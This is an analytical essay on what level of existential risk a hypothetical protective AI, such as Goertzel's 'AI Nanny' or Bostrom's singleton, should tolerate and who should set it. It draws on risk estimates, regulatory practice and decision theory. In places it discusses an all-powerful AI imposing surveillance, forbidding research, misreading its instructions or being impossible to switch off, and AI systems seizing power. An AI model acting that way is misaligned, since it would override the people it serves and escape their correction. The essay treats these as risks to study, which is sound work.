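# Who sets the level of existential risk a protective AI should tolerate

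## Why a protective AI needs a limit above zero

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Several writers have proposed that an advanced AI could keep such risks low by watching for engineered pandemics, preventing wars between great powers and holding back technologies too dangerous to spread. No such system exists. Anyone who wanted to build one would have to decide how much risk it should tolerate, because no protector could remove all of it and each further reduction would mean less freedom, growth or health. Philosophers, economists and regulators have all worked on versions of that decision, mostly for smaller dangers.

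### What counts as an existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how severely, and reserves the term for the worst kind, a disaster that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Most catastrophes don't meet this definition. The Black Death and the two world wars were terrible, but they don't qualify because humanity recovered. A collapse of civilization counts only if people never rebuild.

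The definition has two consequences for a protective AI. First, a risk is judged by the best estimate available at the time, since that is all people can act on. Some people worried before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at that time even though physicists now know it couldn't have done so. Second, permanent stagnation can be an existential disaster even if nobody dies. A world government that used advanced surveillance to freeze technological progress forever would be such a disaster on this definition, so a protector could cause one by stopping progress in the same way.

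Bostrom also explains why anyone would want a protector in place before an existential catastrophe. Societies learned to handle epidemics and car accidents by suffering them and adjusting, which is impossible after extinction.

### The proposal for a protective AI

A protective AI is a hypothetical advanced AI with the power and mandate to keep existential risk down. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called it an "AI Nanny". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he imagined a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it to help abolish disease and scarcity, block technologies that threatened its mission, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years (a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary). Meanwhile, people would work out how to build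 something better. Goertzel's journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) develops the idea further. "Singularity" here means, roughly, the arrival of AI dramatically more intelligent than people.

Bostrom (2005) had already described a more abstract version of the nanny in *What is a Singleton?*. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom imagines a machine that people would hardly notice, which enforces a few background conditions such as security and otherwise leaves them alone. The inhabitants or their elected representatives could choose its goals.

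Neither writer calls this safe. Goertzel concedes that the nanny might misread its instructions, and that people who found a fatal flaw after switching it on might be unable to turn back. Bostrom worries that a singleton would stake everyone's future on a single decision-maker. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate or see that neighboring states are doing better. Under a singleton, they would have no other state to move to or compare with their own. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, records an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that anyone who can program a safe nanny has already solved most, if not all, of the problem of programming a friendly AI in general.

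Suppose an AI does what the people who set its goals meant it to do (researchers call such an AI aligned). Those people still have to tell it what to do. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom considers a country that refuses to regulate self-replicating nanomachines, and argues that other states should intervene with only enough force to "reduce the threat to an acceptable level". He doesn't say what level is acceptable or who decides. For a protective AI, that level is the tolerance level, which is the highest existential risk, per stated period, that the AI allows without intervening.

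### A laboratory technique

Suppose a laboratory invents a way of redesigning viruses. Researchers could use it to build a virus that attacks disease-causing bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill. Somebody could also use it to build a virus that starts a pandemic, on purpose or by mistake, and a bad enough pandemic might end civilization permanently. The protective AI can allow the work, restrict it or stop it.

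Existing technology is already close to this. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used AI to generate viruses that do not occur in nature and that kill even antibiotic-resistant bacteria. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team left certain genomes out of the AI's training data so that the system could not design viruses that infect humans, animals, plants or fungi.

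Bostrom recounts an older, less comforting case in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice, accidentally produced a mousepox virus with 100 percent mortality. Even among vaccinated mice, it killed half. The work soon appeared in the open scientific literature.

### Why zero is not on offer

The obvious instruction is to let no existential risk through at all. The AI could not obey it.

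Some hazards don't depend on anyone's choices. Asteroids are tractable, since with enough warning a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one. Bostrom's example of an intractable hazard is a vacuum collapse, which could have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and would spread at the speed of light, so no protector would see it coming.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts a ceiling on total natural extinction risk, using little more than the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction is a constant *q*, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *q*)<sup>200,000</sup>. If *q* were 1 in 14,000, that chance would be less than one in a million, so the true yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If *q* were 1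 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is only *likely* to be below 1 in 87,000. It may be far below both ceilings, but surviving for a long time can't show that it is zero.

Bostrom judges that the greater dangers come from advanced civilization itself, and these are hard to eliminate because people want the things that create them. If the AI forbids a dangerous laboratory technique, the patients it could have cured stay sick. Everyone else may also be less protected, because the next pandemic could be natural and the forbidden research might have produced the vaccine.

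Governments have already faced this problem. In July 2026, the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or evading the immune system. Microbiologists objected that a prohibition also carries risks. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of banning research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. The drawbacks are already visible. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, 40 projects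 that officials suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can treat.

Banning all technology wouldn't reduce existential risk to zero. If humanity gave up technology permanently, it would be unable to deflect an asteroid, and by Bostrom's definition it would already have suffered an existential catastrophe.

The AI could tighten its controls step by step, from permitting everything to forbidding everything, but the early steps can reduce risk surprisingly little. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers technologies that would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to use them that way would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

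A toy calculation shows why. Suppose nobody knows how many malicious users of the virus technique it would take to bring civilization down. The number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. If a thousand such people exist, the chance that they are enough is 50 percent, since three of the six tenfold steps lie below a thousand. If half of these people are removed, the chance that the remaining five hundred are enough is still about 45 percent.

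To do much better, the AI would have to catch nearly everyone. Bostrom sketches what this might take in a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon." Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time, and when it flags something suspicious, an officer takes a look and may send a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP, and might even save money by suppressing ordinary crime, so its main drawback isn't financial.

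The main drawbacks of such a system are its effects on the people living under it and its potential for misuse. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people blander and more guarded. A world government that adopted a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that would expose its mistakes. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh these harms. But a permanent tyranny can itself be an existential disaster, so an AI that kept pushing the risk from laboratories toward zero could, past some point, increase the total risk.

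Delay also does harm. If the AI holds the technique back for ten years while engineers improve containment, people will keep dying of the disease in the meantime.

A protective AI needs a limit above zero because an instruction to make existential risk as low as possible would justify any sacrifice that reduced the risk at all. Bostrom's 2002 paper contains roughly this instruction in a rule he calls Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome," meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb to help altruists set priorities, and said explicitly that there are other moral objectives. An AI with overwhelming power that took the rule literally would forbid the laboratory technique if the ban lowered existential risk by one part in a trillion, however many patients the cure would have saved, and would then make people wear the neck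 tags.

### A protector that names no level still has one

If the designers find choosing a number distasteful and leave it out, the AI's decisions will still imply one. Suppose it allows the laboratory's work in a high-containment building, where it estimates the annual chance of an existential disaster at one in ten million. But it stops a second laboratory from doing the same work, with the same benefits, in an ordinary building, where it estimates the chance at one in ten thousand. Anyone who knows the two estimates can infer that the AI's tolerance for this kind of work lies between them, and a few more decisions would narrow the range. An AI that never intervened would also have a tolerance level, at least as high as whatever risk the world faced.

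The inference is harder when the benefits differ. An AI might allow a greater risk for a cancer cure than for a better face cream, and then its decisions show how much risk it accepts for a given benefit, not a single fixed limit. Or its decisions might follow no consistent pattern, so that some people bear more danger than others for no reason anyone could give them. A stated level would at least let people notice the inconsistency.

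The American policy shows who decides how much risk to accept when there is no numerical limit. Its stated rationale is that in some cases the "potential benefits of life sciences research do not outweigh the potential risks," which compares the two without giving a threshold. Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice. The government will set up a board to review doubtful proposals, and its members will in effect set the acceptable level of risk for each project.

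Goertzel's nanny has a hidden level of the same kind. He wants it to be strongly inhibited from taking actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. The nanny could therefore reduce risk only as far as majorities would accept its methods. The risk that remained would be its tolerance level, although nobody chose it as one.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

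The probability that the laboratory technique will cause a pandemic that ends civilization is an empirical question, even if the evidence is thin. It depends on facts such as how often containment fails, the biology of the virus, and the number of people who might misuse the technique. Estimates in this field rely heavily on judgment. In 2002, Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and he labeled this a subjective opinion. A sufficiently advanced AI might make far better estimates.

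Whether to accept the risk is a moral question. Two virologists could agree on every fact about the technique, including a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to use it. One would go ahead for the sake of the patients, while the other thinks nobody may gamble with all of humanity to cure some of its members. More data about viruses won't settle this, because they disagree about which risks are acceptable. If an AI estimates risks better than any human, people have good reason to defer to its estimates, but that skill doesn't give it the right to decide which risks everyone else must live with.

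Four of the five premises in Goertzel's argument are empirical, including the claim that advancing technology lets smaller groups do greater damage. He marks the fifth, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable, as normative. Without this premise, a permanent AI nanny would serve just as well as a temporary one.

The separation is imperfect because someone has to decide what counts as a loss before anyone can estimate its probability. That decision hardly matters for extinction by virus, but it matters a great deal for delay. Bostrom points out that if a desirable future has to include the people alive today, then a smooth passage to an advanced civilization eighty years from now would count as an existential catastrophe, since almost all of today's people would be dead by then. He leaves that problem unresolved.

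Experts could set the level of risk the AI tolerates, since they understand the hazards and the drawbacks of controlling them. Voters could set it, directly or through representatives. Each person at risk could have a say over their own exposure, so the laboratory would need their agreement. Or the AI could follow humanity's considered preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer.

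## Stating the limit: what the number has to say

Suppose whoever sets the tolerance level chooses one in a million. That number alone doesn't determine what the protective AI should do about the virus laboratory. It might be the chance that everyone dies, or the chance that civilization falls and never recovers. It might apply to a year or a century, and to this laboratory or to everything humanity does. Depending on which is meant, the AI would have to close the laboratory or could allow a thousand more like it.

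### Which event

The simplest choice is to limit only the risk of extinction. Extinction is easy to recognize, and humanity's long survival gives an upper bound on its natural risk. That survival is weaker evidence about the risk of disasters that leave survivors.

An AI with only that limit would have no reason to prevent a permanent tyranny or a collapse without recovery. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped calculate the natural-extinction ceiling, told Andy Fitch in an interview that such a collapse could happen if a catastrophe ruined the environment so badly that people remained foragers forever.

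If the limit also covers permanent collapse, the AI has to forecast recovery, because even survivors of a collapse couldn't observe whether people will rebuild in 500 years. Suppose the laboratory has a one in 100,000 chance of causing civilization to collapse, and one collapse in ten would be permanent. The existential risk is then one in a million. Someone more hopeful about recovery would report a much smaller number for the same laboratory.

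The limit also has to specify when a catastrophe counts as having happened. In episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says he dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the deaths come later. For an asteroid, that would be the last moment when deflecting it or storing food could have worked. If an AI counted only each year's deaths, a slow disaster could become unstoppable without the AI ever recording a breach of the limit.

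Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the existential risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about one in ten over the next century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, points out that this term might cover only AI systems that seize power for themselves, or might also cover systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey or that faithfully obey a malicious owner. Nobody could enforce a limit on that risk without knowing which of these count.

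### Per year or per century

The hazard rate is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it stays constant at *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 1 − *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>. When *ht* is small, the chance of a catastrophe is about *ht*.

| Hazard rate per year | Risk over a century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
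|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | less than 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | about 0.01% | 99% |

The same risk can sound trivial or frightening depending on the period over which it is measured. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and said this might not seem worth worrying about. It then converted the figure to 9.5 percent a century, which it thought was worth worrying about.

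The period also determines how much risk people may take at once. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that when the hazard rate varies, survival depends on its average over the whole interval. An AI with a limit of 1 percent per century could therefore allow one experiment with a 1 percent chance of disaster, provided it allowed almost no other risk for a hundred years. An AI with a limit of one in 10,000 per year would have to forbid that experiment, although the two limits allow nearly the same total risk over a century.

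Some dangers last as long as humanity stays vulnerable, while others come from a single transition to something new. Forbidding a risky transition could be a mistake. If it would permanently cut the hazard rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million, a strict yearly limit that blocked it would keep humanity at the higher rate.

Any constant risk per century, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough future. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum essay, observed that a risk of one in 10,000 per century, the bottom row of the table, leaves almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years. At that rate, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving even a million years, roughly the time Ord says it has left if it lasts as long as a typical species. Anyone who hopes for a future that long needs a limit that tightens over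 time.

### One activity or everything together

Suppose the limit is one in a million a year for all activities combined, and each laboratory adds one in a billion. A thousand laboratories would use up the allowance. Even if the next one is as careful as the rest, the AI would have to refuse it, close another, or make the existing ones safer. If the AI handed out the allowance first come, first served, it would protect old laboratories from competition by better new ones.

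A limit on each laboratory avoids that problem but leaves the total risk uncontrolled. A million laboratories, each with a one in a billion risk per year, would add up to a risk of one in 1,000 per year.

Adding risks together works only when they are small. Humanity must survive every danger, so the exact method is to multiply the chances of surviving each one. People are not good at working out what follows from this. When Elga et al. (2025) asked participants to divide $100 million among several disasters to maximize the chance of surviving them all, the average allocations differed from the best ones. A sensible allocation depends on both the size of each risk and how far money can reduce it.

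US space regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three, which hardly changed the total, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The paper draws on older industries to work out how companies and regulators could limit the risks from the most advanced AI systems. It also reports that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. Part of that gap comes from scope, since the looser limit covers the transport of dangerous substances and the stricter one covers fixed installations and tunnels.

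Their framework requires a rule about causation. If the laboratory publishes its technique and a stranger misuses it ten years later, the disaster would not have happened without the laboratory. By that test, almost everything contributes to almost everything, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might count only direct effects. Counting only those could leave out too much existential risk. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century, partly because such wars and the tension around them drive people to build worse weapons.

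When an activity worsens a danger that already exists, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But an increase has to be measured against a baseline. If each laboratory may assume that its rivals will do the same work anyway, each can claim to add no risk, and all of them go ahead.

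### How large the risk is now

The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice*. They cover the hundred years after the book was published and include permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in a million |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exploding star | 1 in a billion |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
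| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Spread evenly, a risk of one in six per century is about one in 550 per year, roughly 1,800 times a limit of one in a million per year. Supervolcanoes alone would use up that limit. So it has to be clear whether the total includes hazards that nobody causes. If it does, the AI might have to forbid every laboratory because volcanic risk already reaches the limit. The total should also include risk from the protective AI itself, since AI has the largest number in the table.

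Ord's total assumes that people will respond to the dangers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate would be about one in three if people carried on roughly as they were, though he found "business as usual" hard to define. A tolerance level has the same ambiguity, so the AI needs to know whether to count the precautions it expects people to take when it judges a risk.

These estimates are personal judgments, because scientists cannot rerun the century and count the catastrophes. Ord says each of them could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thinks even that is surprisingly precise for this subject. In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reported that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers, because the old ones were rough and none had moved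 far.

He did distinguish between two reasons climate risk fell. It fell partly because people cut emissions below what he had feared, and partly because scientists learned that extreme warming was less likely than they had thought. This distinction matters for any limit because a new paper could raise the estimated risk above what a protective AI is allowed to tolerate, even if nothing else in the world had changed.

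### A ceiling or a duty to keep reducing

A fixed ceiling gives a laboratory just below it no reason to buy a better air filter, however cheap. Many industries therefore set two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable," which typically means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call this standard vague and say it stifles innovation. A protective AI needs the cost test because a duty to keep reducing risk without one leads back to the neck tags.

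Someone also has to decide what happens when an estimate exceeds the limit. Koessler and colleagues want numerical limits to inform decisions about AI systems without determining them, mainly because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts poorly understand why the systems fail. A strict rule would also give companies a motive to produce low estimates. So crossing the limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They would also use the limit to set rules about things easier to measure, such as which abilities in an AI system call for extra safeguards. For the laboratory, the equivalent would be a containment standard that an inspector can check.

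Koessler and colleagues argue for numerical limits partly because people who fix the acceptable risk in advance can't talk themselves into a higher one later. But they can if the limit is only one consideration among several. Koessler and colleagues would rely on the limit more as estimates improve, so a protective AI that was very good at estimating risk might justify a stricter rule than today's companies could.

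*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to be useful to governments. That may be true, but if a protective AI ignored the forecasts, its decisions would still imply how much risk it tolerates.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose the AI calculates that the laboratory's risk is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument's being sound. Then

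*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if it is flawed, then the second term is one in a million. The real risk is then about a thousand times the calculated one, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. One statistical model of biomedical publishing suggested that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. High stakes don't prevent mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Physicists ran one particle collider for five years before anyone noticed a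 gap in its safety argument.

A mistake in a middling estimate could just as well mean the risk is lower than calculated, but there is hardly any room below one in a billion. Ord and colleagues say their argument doesn't prohibit every act that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the calculated number should stand, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

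The weak point in the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The paper uses one in 1,000 as an illustration and acknowledges that this quantity is the hardest to estimate. If it were one in a billion, the correction would be negligible, but someone would have to justify that number without relying on the failed argument.

If the correction shows that each laboratory's true risk is one in a million a year instead of one in a billion, the total for a thousand laboratories is about one in 1,000 a year, a thousand times the limit. A more intelligent AI would make fewer mistakes, but no argument can fully allow for the possibility that the argument itself is wrong.

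A second, independent argument greatly reduces the error term. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the error term in the example drops to one in a billion. Real independence is hard to get because two arguments often rest on the same theory. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

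### Signs of a badly stated limit

The limit covers too small a unit if a laboratory can meet it by splitting itself into ten companies. If the AI may let the risk grow by 1 percent a year, the risk can double in about 70 years without breaking the limit.

Extreme precision is another bad sign. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of a disaster with a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind such an estimate is far larger, so a limit near that level would test only whether someone was willing to claim a small enough number.

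A usable limit needs more than a number. It might tell the AI to ensure that, in any year, human activity, including the AI's own, has less than a one in 10,000 chance (a placeholder figure) of making human extinction or permanent collapse unavoidable, after allowing for errors in the estimate. It might also bar any project from using more than a thousandth of this allowance without an independent second assessment, and name the people the AI must consult if the total risk exceeds the limit.

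## Deciding whom the AI acts for

A risk limit can specify the event, the period and the activities it covers without settling whose attitude to risk it should reflect. The protective AI could take the risks that the people it protects would take in its place, or those that the people responsible for the whole system would take. The two groups can accept different risks even when they agree on how likely and how bad each outcome would be.

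The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), calls the question of whom an AI acts for the moral proxy problem. It makes little sense to hold a self-driving car or a robot nurse morally responsible for its decisions, so Thoma treats such machines as proxies that act on some human's behalf. That human might be the user or whoever used to make that kind of decision, or it might be a designer or regulator who decides how thousands of these machines behave.

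### One rescue or a hundred

One of Thoma's examples is a computer that dispatches rescue teams. It can send a team to an accident where the team will certainly save one person, or to another where the team has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and a 50 percent chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral computer, meaning one that chooses by the average alone, would always take it. Thoma expects that many human dispatchers would choose the certain rescue, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If the chance of saving three were only 34 percent, the gamble would still save slightly more people on average, but it is very hard to see what would be wrong with refusing it.

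A designer has to think about every accident the computer will ever handle. Suppose it will face this choice many times, and the gambles are independent.

| Number of rescues | Saved by never gambling | Saved on average by always gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

Over a hundred rescues, the cautious program is almost certain to save fewer people. Thoma concludes that a machine acting for its designers should be risk neutral in each decision. Most AI designers already aim for this by building systems to maximize the average value of some score, though they may not notice that they have taken a side.

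The disagreement isn't a coordination problem, in which a common rule could suit everybody. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes such a problem with self-driving cars, where the best collective result is for most people to use cars that minimize total deaths, but individual buyers have reasons to want something else. A dispatcher who prefers the certain rescue gains nothing when other dispatchers gamble, so mutual benefit gives her no reason to accept the designer's rule.

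Both answers have drawbacks. If the AI copies its users' attitudes to risk, its designers knowingly accept a worse total outcome. If it follows its designers, it will sometimes save nobody when it could have saved someone for sure, and the user will face the consequences of a decision she would never have made. Following the designers also gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make. Thoma mentions personal risk settings as one way to respect reasonable disagreement, but doesn't endorse either answer in general. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Thoma suggests that the right answer may vary with context.

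### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Economists have argued about a similar pattern since 1963, when Paul Samuelson wrote about a colleague who refused a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but would accept a hundred of them. On average, he would gain $5,000 from the hundred tosses. He would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer, which has the same 0.04 percent chance as the bad result in the hundred rescues.

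Samuelson thought the colleague was confused. The Economist, in *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?*, recounts his argument, which works backward. After 99 tosses the colleague would face a single toss, and he dislikes single tosses, so he should refuse it. That makes the 99th toss the last one, so he should refuse that too, and so on back to the first. (This assumes he would refuse a single toss however much he had already won or lost.)

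Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, people should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Someone who follows the theory can't refuse the single toss at every level of wealth and still accept the series. But Thoma points out, in the abstract for the Global Priorities Institute seminar *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, that the theory doesn't determine which attitude is mistaken. The colleague could become consistent by accepting single tosses or by refusing the series of a hundred. A designer who wanted to correct people's attitudes to risk before copying them into a machine could therefore make the machine bolder or more timid without violating the theory.

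Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that people who judge whole courses of action, instead of one choice at a time, choose roughly as expected utility theory recommends. This holds even if they follow Lara Buchak's more cautious rule, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments don't defeat the theories that allow risk aversion.

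With machines, the dispatcher faces one rescue and the designer faces a hundred. Each can have a reasonable attitude to their own choice, so nobody has to be inconsistent.

### Extinction does not average out

The designer's argument works only if the gambles are independent, a condition Thoma states. Suppose instead that all hundred rescues depend on the same weather forecast, so that every gamble succeeds if it is right and fails if it is wrong. Always gambling still saves 150 people on average, but it now has a 50 percent chance of saving 300 and otherwise saves nobody. The designer then faces the dispatcher's choice with a hundred times as many lives at stake, and could reasonably prefer to save a hundred people for certain.

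Extinction is worse than a wrong forecast because no later gambles can make up for it. Suppose a thousand laboratories use the virus technique, each with a 10 percent chance of finding a cure that saves 10,000 lives and a one in a billion chance of causing extinction. The number of cures is fairly predictable, at about a hundred and almost certainly between 70 and 130. The extinction risks add up to about one in a million. In a population of eight billion, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but the actual number killed by extinction would be either zero or eight billion. If ten times as many laboratories open, the proportion that find a cure becomes more predictable, but extinction becomes ten times as likely.

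The fact that an option will almost certainly turn out better is a good reason to choose it only when the unlikely result is bearable. If the hundred independent rescues go badly, the computer saves perhaps 95 people instead of 100, and the chance that it saves fewer than 75 is below one in a million. Allowing the laboratories would also almost certainly turn out better, since 999,999 times in a million they save about a million lives and humanity survives, but in the remaining case everyone dies. Choosing whatever will almost certainly turn out better would even justify a face cream with a one in a million chance of ending the human race.

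This doesn't prove that the AI should be risk averse. Someone could still weigh a million expected lives saved against 8,000 expected deaths (leaving out future generations) and allow the laboratories. Defenders of expected utility theory can't use the argument from the rescue computer here, but they have other arguments that rest on axioms of rational choice and apply to a single gamble as much as to a long series.

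### Shared and separate risks

A policy that gives each of eight billion people a separate one in a million chance of dying would kill about 8,000 people, almost certainly between 7,600 and 8,400. A policy that gives humanity a single one in a million chance of extinction would kill either nobody or everybody. Each person's chance of death is the same under both policies, so an AI that acted for individuals, and considered only each one's chance of survival, would have no reason to prefer either.

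The economist Arthur Robson found an evolutionary reason why people might care about the difference. He and Larry Samuelson explain it with a simple model in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (2019). In the model, each organism reproduces and then dies, and a coin toss determines how many offspring it has. Organisms average two offspring on heads and half an offspring on tails.

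If each organism tosses its own coin, the population multiplies by 1.25 every generation, and a thousand organisms become about 9,300 after ten generations. If they all share one coin, five heads and five tails leave the population at a thousand, because each halving cancels a doubling. If the two averages are *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, the long-run growth rate is ln((*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>)/2) with separate coins and (ln *f*<sub>1</sub> + ln *f*<sub>2</sub>)/2 with a shared one, which is lower whenever *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> differ. Natural selection should therefore favor creatures that avoid shared risks more strongly than individual risks of the same size.

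Robatto and Szentes showed that the result disappears in a model where organisms of every age breed continuously and the shared risk affects the population's growth rate. In their model, a population that grows at 3 percent half the time and 1 percent the other half ends up the same size as one that grows steadily at 2 percent. Robson and Samuelson recovered the original result by adding the realistic assumption that the young can't breed. But they also found that rare shared changes in death rates can make a population grow faster than constant death rates with the same average.

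That exception concerns a spell of higher death rates, which is different from a disaster that kills much of the population at once, so it doesn't rule out a lesson about extinction. Robatto and Szentes themselves separate the two in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example of the second kind in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. A 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that only 3 percent of the population survives adds about one percentage point to each individual's yearly risk of death, but it lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 points.

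The calculation fails when nobody survives. It multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by the logarithm of the surviving fraction, so the penalty grows without limit as that fraction approaches zero. An AI that adopted this rule would forbid every avoidable risk of extinction, however small, which is again a demand for zero risk. At best, the evolutionary argument supports extra caution about shared risks, but it doesn't establish how much.

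Some evidence suggests that people have the attitude Robson predicted. Robson and Robalino describe experiments by Oprea and Robalino (2024) in which participants chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. Participants earned money for every box if the laser missed their stack and nothing if it hit, so a risk-neutral player would choose 25. Participants playing alone averaged 19.5. They played slightly safer when the same shot also decided the earnings of 30 other people. They did so even when they had no control over the others' stacks, so reluctance to gamble on someone else's behalf can't be the whole explanation.

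The effect was statistically significant but small, about the size of the difference in risk aversion between men and women. Losing the same bet as 30 strangers is also very different from extinction. And a protective AI shouldn't necessarily respect a preference just because it helped our ancestors multiply. In a 1997 mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that Robson's result might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. Readers could interpret this difference as either a bias for the AI to correct or a value for it to protect.

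Evolution may also have given people different attitudes to risk. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, find that a population grows fastest when its members differ in how strongly they avoid shared risk. If people do differ in this way, the AI has no single human attitude to copy.

### Eight billion principals

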